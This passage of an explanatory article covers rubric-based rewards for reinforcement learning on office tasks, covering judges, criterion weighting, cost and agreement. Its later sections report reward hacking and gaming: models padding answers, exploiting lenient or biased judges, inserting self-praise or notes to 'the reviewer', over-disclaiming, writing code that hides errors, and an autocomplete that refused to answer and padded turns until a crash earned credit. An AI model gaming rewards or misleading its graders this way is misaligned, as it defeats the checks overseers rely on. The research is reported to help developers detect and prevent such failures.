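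The gains shrank as tasks were added. The first 5,000 raised the rating by 447 points, while going from 75,000 to 110,000 added only 13. Going from 30,000 to 110,000 added 82, about as much as better planning and repair had added at 5,000. This fits the warning from Erdil and colleagues about quantity. But the student, rated 1565, was also approaching its teacher, GLM-5.3, rated 1646, and a student that only imitates has little opportunity to surpass its teacher. The levelling off could mean that the student had nothing more to learn from the tasks, or nothing more to learn from GLM-5.3. With a reward instead of a teacher, the same 110,000 tasks might keep helping for longer. In *WorkGenesis*, where the student stayed further below its teacher, the rating was still rising at 20,000 tasks.

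The tasks in *WorkGenesis* would take less work to use for reinforcement learning than WorkFactory's, because they come with rubrics that a model judge could use to give rewards. WorkFactory doesn't produce a grader. Its software rejects trajectories that repeat themselves or produce nothing substantial, but for 95% of tasks nothing compares the quality of the deliverable with anything else. If GLM-5.3 got a supplier's cost wrong, the student model learned to imitate the wrong calculation. Both groups name reinforcement learning as a next step.

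### Whether the tasks inherit the models' blind spots

In *WorkGenesis*, the same model writes the task, attempts it, decides what caused any failures, makes the repairs and then serves as the teacher. The audit covers only criteria on which the agent lost points. If the model is mistaken about something, it can write the error into the files and the rubric, repeat it when doing the work, and give that work full marks, so nothing prompts a repair. For example, if it had written 36 instead of 63 in the formula for the machine guard, the minimum distance would have come out at about 21 inches instead of 35. Every file would have agreed, the agent would have calculated 21, and the task would have passed.

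So the audit tests whether a task is consistent but can't establish that it is true. The fault table shows a similar limit in *WorkFactory*, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash both built the tasks and checked them for faults. Repair cut the share of tasks with contradictory files by 21 percentage points. A model can find contradictions by comparing the files, but to detect a false statement it needs correct information, either from training or from looking it up. After repair, the measured rate of false statements was 1.3%, which includes only those the model detected. The rate could be low because the tasks are accurate or because the model makes the same factual errors when checking tasks as when writing them.

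If the agent fails at something difficult but fair, the model may also make the opposite mistake, deciding that the criterion was too strict and softening it. *WorkGenesis* warns the model against this, but the judgement is made by the same model that just failed at the work. Repeated over thousands of tasks, this would remove the requirements the model is worst at, which are the ones it most needs to practise.

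The published results don't directly measure either problem, but they do show that students pick up their teachers' working style. GLM-5.3 took an average of 61 turns per task and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 38. On new assignments, their students took 100 and 54, respectively. Students probably pick up their teachers' mistaken beliefs too.

There is also some evidence that the abilities of the model that builds the tasks don't limit the student much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which built all the tasks in *WorkFactory*, has a rating of 1427. After training on those tasks, the 35-billion-parameter student reached 1565 and a 27-billion-parameter student reached 1612. A model can apparently write a useful assignment that it couldn't do very well itself. People with experience in each job wrote the GDPval assignments, so the students' gains can't consist only of learning the quirks of machine-written tasks.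 These ratings would still not reveal a blind spot that the student, the teacher and the model judge all share.

Replication training is better protected because the software checks each test against the original program. If an agent writes a test based on a wrong belief about what the program does, the program fails it and the software deletes the test. Blind spots can still affect which features the agents test, but they can't cause a wrong answer to be accepted as correct. Office tasks have no equivalent check. The closest is the real documents in *WorkGenesis*, which can be used to check only the facts they contain.

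Using different models to build, attempt and audit the tasks would catch mistakes that only some of the models make, but a lab would need people to find the mistakes they all make. Neither group reports having professionals in the relevant occupations check a sample of its tasks, although this would cost little compared with a training run. Having them attempt 200 four-hour tasks at $100 an hour would cost $80,000, and they could tell the lab how often the files contain something that anyone in the job would know to be wrong.

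## How is open-ended professional work scored during training?

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and most office work doesn't produce one. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), who leads applied research at the AI training company Prime Intellect, says that people can often judge an agent's work afterward but can't write a complete rule for judging it beforehand. A program can confirm that a refund reached the customer's account, but not that the agent handled the customer well.

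### From a deliverable to a number

Some of the scoring can still be exact. If the deliverable is a financial model (a spreadsheet that projects a company's revenue, costs and cash), a program can check that the balance sheet balances and that the totals change when someone changes the interest rate. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can't establish whether 12% annual growth is a sensible assumption.

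Another method is to compare the attempt with an expert's deliverable. This works well when the task is to reproduce something. In *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, Xiaomi scores attempts to copy a visual design mostly by similarity measures, such as how closely the pixels match. But a good memo can look nothing like the expert's, so a model has to judge which is better. Early in training, the model being trained may lose to the expert every time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from GRPO. Losing a comparison also doesn't show what was wrong with the attempt. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores on separate criteria can be converted into a preference between two answers, but a single preference label loses the detail about criteria.

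A rubric can combine exact checks with a model's judgment. Xiaomi's office tasks use yes-or-no criteria, with code checking things like database values and file formats and a model judging the open-ended content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses both a model and a tool within a single criterion. The judge model finds the relevant figure in the answer and passes it to the tool, which checks whether it is right, so the score doesn't depend on the judge's arithmetic.

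### A credit memo with five criteria

The method in its present form comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025). They gave a language model a question and a reference answer and had it write a rubric for that question. They asked for four kinds of criteria: essential, important, optional and pitfalls (common mistakes). They also told the model that the reference answer might not be exhaustive. So the expert's answer helps to define good work, but an attempt doesn't have to resemble it.

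A judge then decides whether the attempt meets each criterion. If $m_j$ is 1 when it meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A response's rubric score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having a judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating.

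Suppose a furniture maker wants to borrow $2 million, but its cash flow would cover only 90% of the repayments. The bank wants a credit memo, and the right recommendation is to decline. One attempt is a tidy memo that recommends approval. Another recommends declining and gives sound reasons, but doesn't follow the bank's template or cite sources for its figures.

| Criterion | Weight | Tidy memo | Untidy memo |
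|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends declining the loan | 3 | No | Yes |
| Calculates that cash flow covers 90% of repayments | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that one customer accounts for most sales | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the bank's template | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives a source for every figure | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **12** | **9/12 = 0.75** | **8/12 = 0.67** |

The tidy memo scores higher because it loses only the 3 points for the recommendation, while the untidy one loses 4 points for presentation. The judge scored both memos correctly, but a bank that followed the tidy memo's advice would probably lose money.

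GRPO can magnify this small gap. If four tidy memos score 0.75 and four untidy ones score 0.67 in a group of eight attempts, dividing by the standard deviation gives the tidy memos an advantage of +1 and the untidy ones −1, the same as in a pass-or-fail task where half the attempts were right. Without the division, which some developers have dropped, the advantages would be only about ±0.04, though still in the wrong direction.

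Raising the weight of the recommendation to 5 fixes this example, because the tidy memo then scores 9/14 = 0.64 and the untidy one scores 10/14 = 0.71. This fix is harder to apply to long rubrics. *WorkGenesis* generates about 42 criteria per task, and if the recommendation counts for 4 points and the other 41 criteria count for 1 each, a memo with the wrong recommendation loses only 4 of 45 points, or 9% of the score.

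### Vetoes, penalties and partial credit

Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion in their prompt as one whose omission "invalidates the response", but in their formula omission only lowers the score. A veto would invalidate the response, as the definition says. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers tasks with images, a confirmed pitfall triggers a veto that cancels all the credit an answer earned on the other criteria. If recommending approval were a pitfall, the tidy memo would score 0. A technical fault, such as a judge's reply that the software can't read, doesn't trigger the veto.

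A penalty is milder. *Autorubric*, a software framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), allows criteria to have negative weights. It subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the total of the positive weights and keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 6 for recommending approval, the tidy memo would score (9 − 6)/12 = 0.25.

Vetoes can erase useful differences in score when the model is still bad at the task. If all eight attempts recommend approval, a veto gives them all 0, and a careful analysis with the wrong conclusion scores no higher than a blank page. A penalty big enough to wipe out every score would have the same effect. Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the untidy memo recommends declining unless the owner guarantees the debt, and the judge misreads this as approval, the memo loses 0.25 under the ordinary formula but its whole score under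 a veto.

Partial credit preserves differences between imperfect attempts. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* can give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, so a memo that puts the coverage at 95% because it left out one lease payment might get half of that criterion's three points. Even with yes-or-no criteria, a rubric distinguishes more attempts than a single pass-or-fail check, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues. Five such criteria allow 32 combinations of verdicts, although the weights in the credit memo's rubric reduce these to 11 different scores.

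When a model gets credit for each requirement it meets, it can earn a high average score without completing any task. *CompoWorld* (2026) tested its trained model on AutomationBench, a set of office workflows that run across several applications. The model averaged 73% with partial credit but met every requirement in only 32% of the tasks. Partial success may not matter to a customer whose record was updated but who never got the promised email.

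### Changing the weights during training

*CompoWorld* tries to close this gap by giving more reward for the criteria that few attempts satisfy. Its tasks take place in simulated services such as email and calendars. In one, the agent prepares a community event and has to move it online if snow appears in the forecast. After a group of attempts, the training software calculates the share $p_j$ that met each criterion and sets the weight for that group to

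$$w_j = \lambda + (1 - p_j)$$

The small constant $\lambda$, which is 0.01 in the experiments, stops a weight from reaching zero. Applied to eight credit memos, the formula could give these weights:

| Criterion | Attempts that meet it | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends declining the loan | 2 of 8 | 0.76 |
| Calculates cash-flow coverage | 6 of 8 | 0.26 |
| Notes the dependence on one customer | 4 of 8 | 0.51 |
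| Follows the template | 7 of 8 | 0.135 |
| Gives sources | 7 of 8 | 0.135 |

The tidy memo now scores 1.04/1.80 = 0.58 and the untidy one 1.53/1.80 = 0.85. As more attempts get the recommendation right, the weight on that criterion falls, and the criteria the model still misses count for a larger share of the score.

*CompoWorld* compares training runs of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this reweighting. On a separate evaluation set, the reweighted run started lower (0.63 against 0.68), overtook the ordinary run around step 50 and led by 0.76 to 0.67 at step 140. Part of that gap arose because the ordinary run had fallen from 0.70 near step 110. The benefit on outside benchmarks was much smaller, with reinforcement learning adding an average of 1.2 points to the scores reached through imitation. It brought no improvement on AutomationBench, where the model passed 32.67%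 of tasks after imitation and 32.33% after reinforcement learning.

These criteria are also easier to judge than a credit memo's, because programs check them against the final state of the services. The larger problem for professional work is that the new weights depend on how rarely a criterion is met, not on how important it is. If seven of eight memos recommended declining and only two followed the template, following the template would get a weight of 0.76 and recommending declining would get 0.135.

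*MetaRubric*, by Fan and Yoon (2026), limits this. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails, but it first sorts all criteria by severity, from nice-to-have to must-have, with a top class for things an answer must not do. An adjustment can't move a minor criterion above a more serious one of the same type. Together, several minor criteria could still outweigh a major one, as they did in the credit memo. The method scored 6 to 20 points higher than GRPO with a fixed rubric on a medical question-answering test, and 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on a set of difficult health conversations. Fan and Yoon also changed several other parts of the reward, so these gains don't measure what the weights contributed.

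Changing the weights doesn't help with a criterion that every attempt fails. For these cases, *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes the attempts instead. It groups criteria from different questions into shared abilities, such as using evidence, and tracks which ones the model is weak at. When attempts almost never show one of these weaker abilities, the model gets extra guidance towards it while writing half of them. The model is then trained to produce the better answers without the guidance, which stops once the model can manage alone. Scores on science questions rose by up to 7.4 points over the starting model. A bank could do the same by reminding the model, in half of its attempts, to compare cash flow with repayments before recommending anything.

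### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Two memos can earn the same number of points for different reasons, and a weighted sum treats them as equal. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, by Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), borrows a method from educational testing to tell them apart. They treat each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. If an attempt's overall quality is $z$, the probability that it meets the criterion is

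$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question and the criterion, and the software keeps updating it as the judge's verdicts come in. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an attempt, given a starting assumption that most attempts are near average.

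Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and equal discrimination of 1, and the prior for an attempt's quality is a standard normal distribution. An attempt that meets the easy and medium criteria gets an estimated quality of about 0.34. One that meets the medium and hard criteria but misses the easy one gets 0.25, because a good attempt would rarely miss the easy one. Among weak attempts, meeting only the hard criterion gives −0.25, which is higher than the −0.34 for meeting only the easy one, because the surprising verdict again moves the estimate most.

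A small Qwen model trained with this reward on medical, scientific and general questions gave answers that met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than when it was trained using ordinary GRPO with weighted points. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and scientific criteria. Two other small models showed almost no overall difference (−0.2 and +0.1 points). Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition once, so even the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck.

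The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. That may be reasonable for a medical answer, where someone who knows the subject tends to get most things right, but it doesn't hold for the tidy memo, which is well presented but shows bad judgement. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that estimating more than one quality could handle rubrics with trade-offs. The reward also doesn't use the points that an expert assigned, so a bank couldn't make the recommendation count for more by raising its weight.

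### Judges that inspect the work

A judge that only reads a finished document can't see whether the formulas in a spreadsheet work. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi puts the grader inside the environment where the model worked, so that it can look at the files, the results of running the code and the steps the model took. It uses this approach for programming. For some tasks that the model usually passes, an agent first compares several attempts and writes two rubrics, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the model went about the work. The reward for later attempts is

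$$R = R^{\text{test}} \times S^{\text{solution}} \times S^{\text{behaviour}}$$

The test result is 1 or 0, so an attempt that fails the tests scores 0. Two passing attempts might score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. With tests alone, both would score 1, and a group in which every attempt passed would provide no training signal.

For its other programming tasks, Xiaomi has the grader rank the passing attempts and shifts credit towards the better ones. Suppose two of four attempts pass. Without the usual division, each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the grader gives the better pass a quality factor of 1 and the other 0.5, their advantages become about +0.67 and +0.33. The total credit for passing stays the same, and the failures stay at −0.5.

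Xiaomi tested the ranking but published no comparison for the multiplied rewards. It trained its smaller model on code twice, once with ranking and once without. Without ranking, the attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With ranking, the length grew slowly and the pass rate kept rising through step 52. Separate audits found that the model trained without ranking increasingly wrote code that hid errors or added unnecessary features to increase its chance of passing.

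The multiplied reward needs a reliable first factor, which tests provide in programming. For the credit memo, a bank could use the recommendation itself if the right answer is clear. There is more to test in a financial model, where a grader with access to the spreadsheet can change an input and see what happens, and much less in a strategy paper.

### Whether graded rewards teach more than pass or fail

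Researchers at the investment company Vanguard compared the two kinds of reward in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find the right documents. The pass-or-fail reward depended on whether an answer appeared near the top of the results. A graded version gave more credit for answers higher up. The full version added a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewritten question still asked for the same information. A model judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2.

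| Reward or method | Groups with a usable signal | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | – | 67.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results plus expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Pass-or-fail training achieved almost nothing, which is unsurprising since over 93% of the groups gave GRPO nothing to learn from. Grading the search results fixed that problem, but searching with the trained model's rewritten questions only worked as well as searching with the originals. The rubric barely increased the number of useful groups, yet it was the only reward that led to better results than not rewriting. So a graded reward has to measure the right things as well as give different scores to different attempts. Vanguard wants to use the method in finance but tested it on general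 factual questions.

Graded rewards, which give partial credit, don't always work better than all-or-nothing rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models on tasks with two requirements, giving either 0.5 for each one met or 1 only for meeting both. If the model met the two requirements about equally often at the start, both methods tended to work well. If one requirement was much easier than the other, the all-or-nothing reward sometimes taught the model to meet both faster, probably because partial credit lets a model earn half the reward by meeting only the easier one. In other cases with unequal difficulty, the model learned both requirements quickly with partial credit but failed to learn with all-or-nothing rewards. A developer may therefore have to try both methods.

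*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions gave better results than using either alone.

A trial by Rao and Callison-Burch shows that a rubric experiment can be run with few resources, but that its result can be uncertain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 321 prompts with complicated instructions, using expert-curated rubrics. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. But they chose the best checkpoint using the same 81 prompts, which exaggerates the gain. When they generated new answers and had a different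 model judge them, the gain shrank to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Who writes the criteria, and whether judges agree

Someone still has to decide what good work is. At Vanguard, experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into the rubric. This took little expert time because the same four criteria apply to every question. But each credit memo needs its own criteria, such as the one about the furniture maker's largest customer, so a developer with thousands of tasks usually has a model write the criteria.

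To check its model-written criteria, Xiaomi collects attempts from stronger and weaker models, and a reviewing agent looks for criteria that reject valid work or accept incomplete work. Xiaomi also has judges score the same attempts repeatedly and treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity.

Experts don't fully agree either. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, apply criteria to research reports, and compared their judgments with those of three models. *LexRubric* (2026) made a similar comparison between three legal experts and one model. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the judge from its training run with two of the paper's authors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two models on reports about AI research.

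These studies report raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If two judges each pass 80% of criteria at random, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

| Source | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
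| *FinResearchBench II* | Analysts with each other | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Models with analysts | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| *LexRubric* | A model with legal experts | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | A model with two authors | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two models with each other | 78.5% | 0.53 |

The models agreed with the analysts slightly more than the analysts agreed with each other. This means that much of the disagreement comes from the work and the criteria, so a better judge wouldn't remove it. It doesn't make the models better analysts, because a judge that usually takes the middle view between a strict analyst and a lenient one will agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

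Random errors matter less with a long rubric. If a judge gets 15% of verdicts wrong, independently of each other, the random error in a score from five equally weighted criteria has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85 / 5} \approx 0.16$, twice the gap between the two credit memos. With 42 criteria, it falls to about 0.06.

Errors that a judge makes consistently don't average out like this. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that earned credit in training and had a model delete the content that a criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini, a small judge, still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. Such a judge might credit a memo for noting the dependence on one customer when it only says that the bank should consider concentration risk. A model in training could also learn to exploit this leniency. *MetaRubric* has the judge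 give separate scores for whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and supports it, then uses the lowest.

Agreement between models also doesn't establish that they are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on questions about culture. When the rubric was about how well an answer did the task, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation between people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. Making a criterion clearer to a model doesn't necessarily bring the model's reading of it closer to what an expert meant. For *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On health conversations and chat, the judges' agreement with each other and with people didn't improve enough to meet preset thresholds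 in either case.

The most important criteria may also be the hardest to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's two models disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. *FinResearchBench II* keeps only criteria on which its three models agree. A training rubric built that way could have many criteria about the template and few about whether the loan is a good idea.

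### What judging costs

Human grading is too expensive at this scale. One step of training in *MiMo-V2.6* produces about 25,000 attempts. Having people grade them would cost about $420,000, at ten minutes per attempt and $100 an hour. Xiaomi's automated grading cost roughly $330,000 for the entire run, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

Judging 12,800 short answers in Rao and Callison-Burch's trial cost about $12, or a tenth of a cent each. They recommend a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the others. This makes long work more expensive to judge, because the judge has to process the whole text again for each criterion. If a memo and its supporting files come to 50,000 tokens, the rubric has 42 criteria and there are 16 attempts, separate requests would process 33.6 million tokens per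 task. Judging all the criteria in one request per attempt would take only 0.8 million. The attempts themselves would total about 2 million, at the length typical of Xiaomi's runs. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, which narrows the difference between the two methods but doesn't remove it.

A developer can also judge fewer criteria. Yazdani and colleagues found that in 52% to 80% of cases, a criterion got the same verdict for every attempt in a group, so under the ordinary formula it had no effect on which attempts scored higher. Their method predicts which criteria will be most informative and sends only those to the judge. Using half the criteria cut the time for each training step by 24% to 29%, and the model did about as well as one trained by ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. When they picked half at random for ordinary GRPO, the score fell by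 2.3 points.

Using a cheaper judge is the simplest way to save money, but the choice of judge can change the results. On one test of chatbot answers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels 60% of the time, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano 51% and an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model 19%. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict changed these figures by about five percentage points at most. In Yazdani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's repeated verdicts differed from its majority verdict only 1.3% of the time, so paying for three verdicts instead of one would seldom change a score.

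## How do the scores go wrong?

A consistent judge can make the same mistake every time, and a model in training will gradually learn which of those mistakes earn it points. A score can also be wrong because of the rubric or the software around the task, or because nobody knows yet how the work will turn out.

Suppose a criterion for a contract review asks for the termination clause and its notice period. If the model mentions only the clause and the judge still gives it the point, the judge has made an error that a better judge would avoid.

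A market-research report can earn undeserved points even if the judge makes no errors, because the rubric may leave out something that matters. If the rubric lists eight competitors to cover but has no criterion about invented figures, a report that covers all eight with made-up market shares gets full marks.

A model can also exploit the environment. Suppose a program checks a bank reconciliation by confirming that the unexplained difference is zero. The model can pass this check by moving the difference into a miscellaneous account without finding out what caused it.

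Sometimes the true result doesn't exist yet when the grader has to give a score. Whether a bank should lend to the furniture maker depends on whether the company would repay. The bank finds this out over several years, and only if it makes the loan. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, but the bank can make only one decision about each loan. Even then, repayment depends partly on luck, so one loan reveals little about the quality of the memo behind it. If 2% of loans approved on good memos default and 4% of those approved on bad ones do, a bank would need about 1,100 loans of each kind to detect the difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level).

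So a developer scores the memo on what an experienced lender thinks of it today. Expert opinion is a reasonable substitute in lending, where experts have seen many loans go bad. It is much worse for a product launch, where the result depends on what customers choose, as Reed argued. Better judges and rubrics can bring the score closer to expert opinion, but they can't add knowledge the experts lack.

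### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

When a model's rubric score rises during training, the work may be better, the judge may be making more mistakes, or the rubric may be rewarding the wrong things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, presents a way to tell these apart. The researchers looked for judge errors by changing the judge while keeping the same rubric, and for gaps in the rubric by having the judges assess the work without it.

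They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions in one set of runs and 19,800 science questions in another. Each set had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but did not affect the rewards.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, and calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

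$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet it. If the judge starts crediting 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 65 of them, $E_t$ is 65%.

| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credit the panel rejects | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | Growth in answer length |
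|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 | 4.1 times |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 | 2.4 times |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 | 2.8 times |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 | 1.6 times |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the model was learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. On answers from the untrained model, it had wrongly passed only about twice as many medical criteria and under four times as many science criteria, so a judge's error rate on ordinary answers understates the damage it can do in training. Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud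 and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the share of rejected credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score climbed to about 0.32 and stayed there.

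The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some of them, as in the contract review. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. For example, a memo might be negative about a loan but never recommend declining it. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training, so a developer could write criteria that avoid these weaknesses, for example by splitting a compound criterion into two.

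The panel can be wrong too. The strong judge agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the individual panel members did, and all of them scored around 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credit in the strong-judge runs. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates an underestimate because they count a credit as wrong only when all three panel members reject it, but all three could reject a valid credit if they share a mistaken belief.

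### What the strong judge didn't fix

The last two columns of the table show that even the strong judge's runs produced longer and worse answers. In the medical run, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Completeness improved by about one point out of seven, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

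The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried under 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good credit memo should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead a bank.

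Another of the study's results makes this more plausible. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 when given the criteria, higher than the trained model ever scored without them. So the model could already write most of what the rubric rewarded, and training largely taught it to predict the criteria. A model that isn't given the criteria can improve its chances of earning points by mentioning as many facts as possible.

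However, the comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with this instruction, but it favours the shorter answers of the untrained model, so the 78.4% may be somewhat too high. The researchers also did each run only once and didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would solve the problem.

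### Which flaws a model finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an answer's rubric score if it had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing or praise for itself. Because they recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could see when a small Qwen model began earning the bonus instead of improving its answers.

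This happened in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the irrelevant feature was already more common in good answers. If good memos use more headings, for example, training reinforces the headings along with the analysis, and the model can later keep the headings and drop the analysis. The biases a model exploits soonest may therefore be the easiest to overlook, because good work often has the same features.

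A planted bias in the judge could leave the model worse than it was before training. On medical questions, training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge also rewarded self-praise, training lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

Models also learn to praise their own answers when nobody has deliberately rewarded them for it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model trained to follow complicated instructions began adding statements like "all instructions are followed" to its answers to mislead the judge. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Anthropic noticed its Claude Mythos Preview model, then in training, writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. A bank could hardly use a credit memo with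 thirty caveats, even if a judge considered it honest.

### An autocomplete that learned not to answer

Trevor Chow's *RL turns smart models into useful products* describes a small project in which attempts to fix the reward kept creating new problems. The task was to complete a sentence about a company's finances as someone types it, for example in a memo, so that they don't have to look up the figure. Chow filled a database with figures from companies' annual and quarterly reports and generated sentences with known completions. Some sentences needed no completion, so the right answer was an empty reply. The model had one tool for searching the database and another for returning its answer.

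In the end, a few hours of reinforcement learning on a single chip raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43% to 93%, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. The Qwen model was also about three times as fast, with 95% of its responses arriving within 1.1 seconds. Chow kept some companies, periods and types of figure out of the training data for this test, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers.

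Chow first rewarded only correct answers. The model rarely got any reward and struggled to learn how to use the tools, so Chow added rewards for good searches and penalties for unnecessary ones. The model then responded to every prompt with a message that no completion was needed.

Chow worked out that never answering was the best strategy under the new reward. As an invented example, suppose 30% of sentences need no completion and a correct response earns 1 point. A model that never answers scores 0.30 on average. A model that tries every time and is right 43% of the time would score 0.43, but if 60% of its attempts also include a bad search, with a penalty of 0.25 points each, its average falls to 0.43 − 0.15 = 0.28, which is lower than the score for never answering.

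Chow changed the weights, and the model began making many searches until something worked. Chow then limited the number of turns. The score improved, but the model used more turns than before. The logs showed that it was filling its turns with meaningless characters until it reached the limit. The environment then passed "No response" to the judge, which marked it correct whenever the right answer was an empty reply.

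The judge was right that an empty reply can be correct, and the limit on turns was a sensible precaution, but together they let a crash earn credit. This failure did not require a clever model. Chow noticed it only because the number of turns looked wrong. The model's distance from its starting point and the size of each update also jumped at the same time.

Other faults took reward away from good work. The database stored some figures in the wrong units, so that $9 billion appeared as $9 billion billion, and the search tool rejected "sg&a" because it accepted only "selling, general and administrative". These faults also teach the model the wrong lesson, and a developer who looks only for undeserved rewards would miss them.

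### Why penalties can hide the problem

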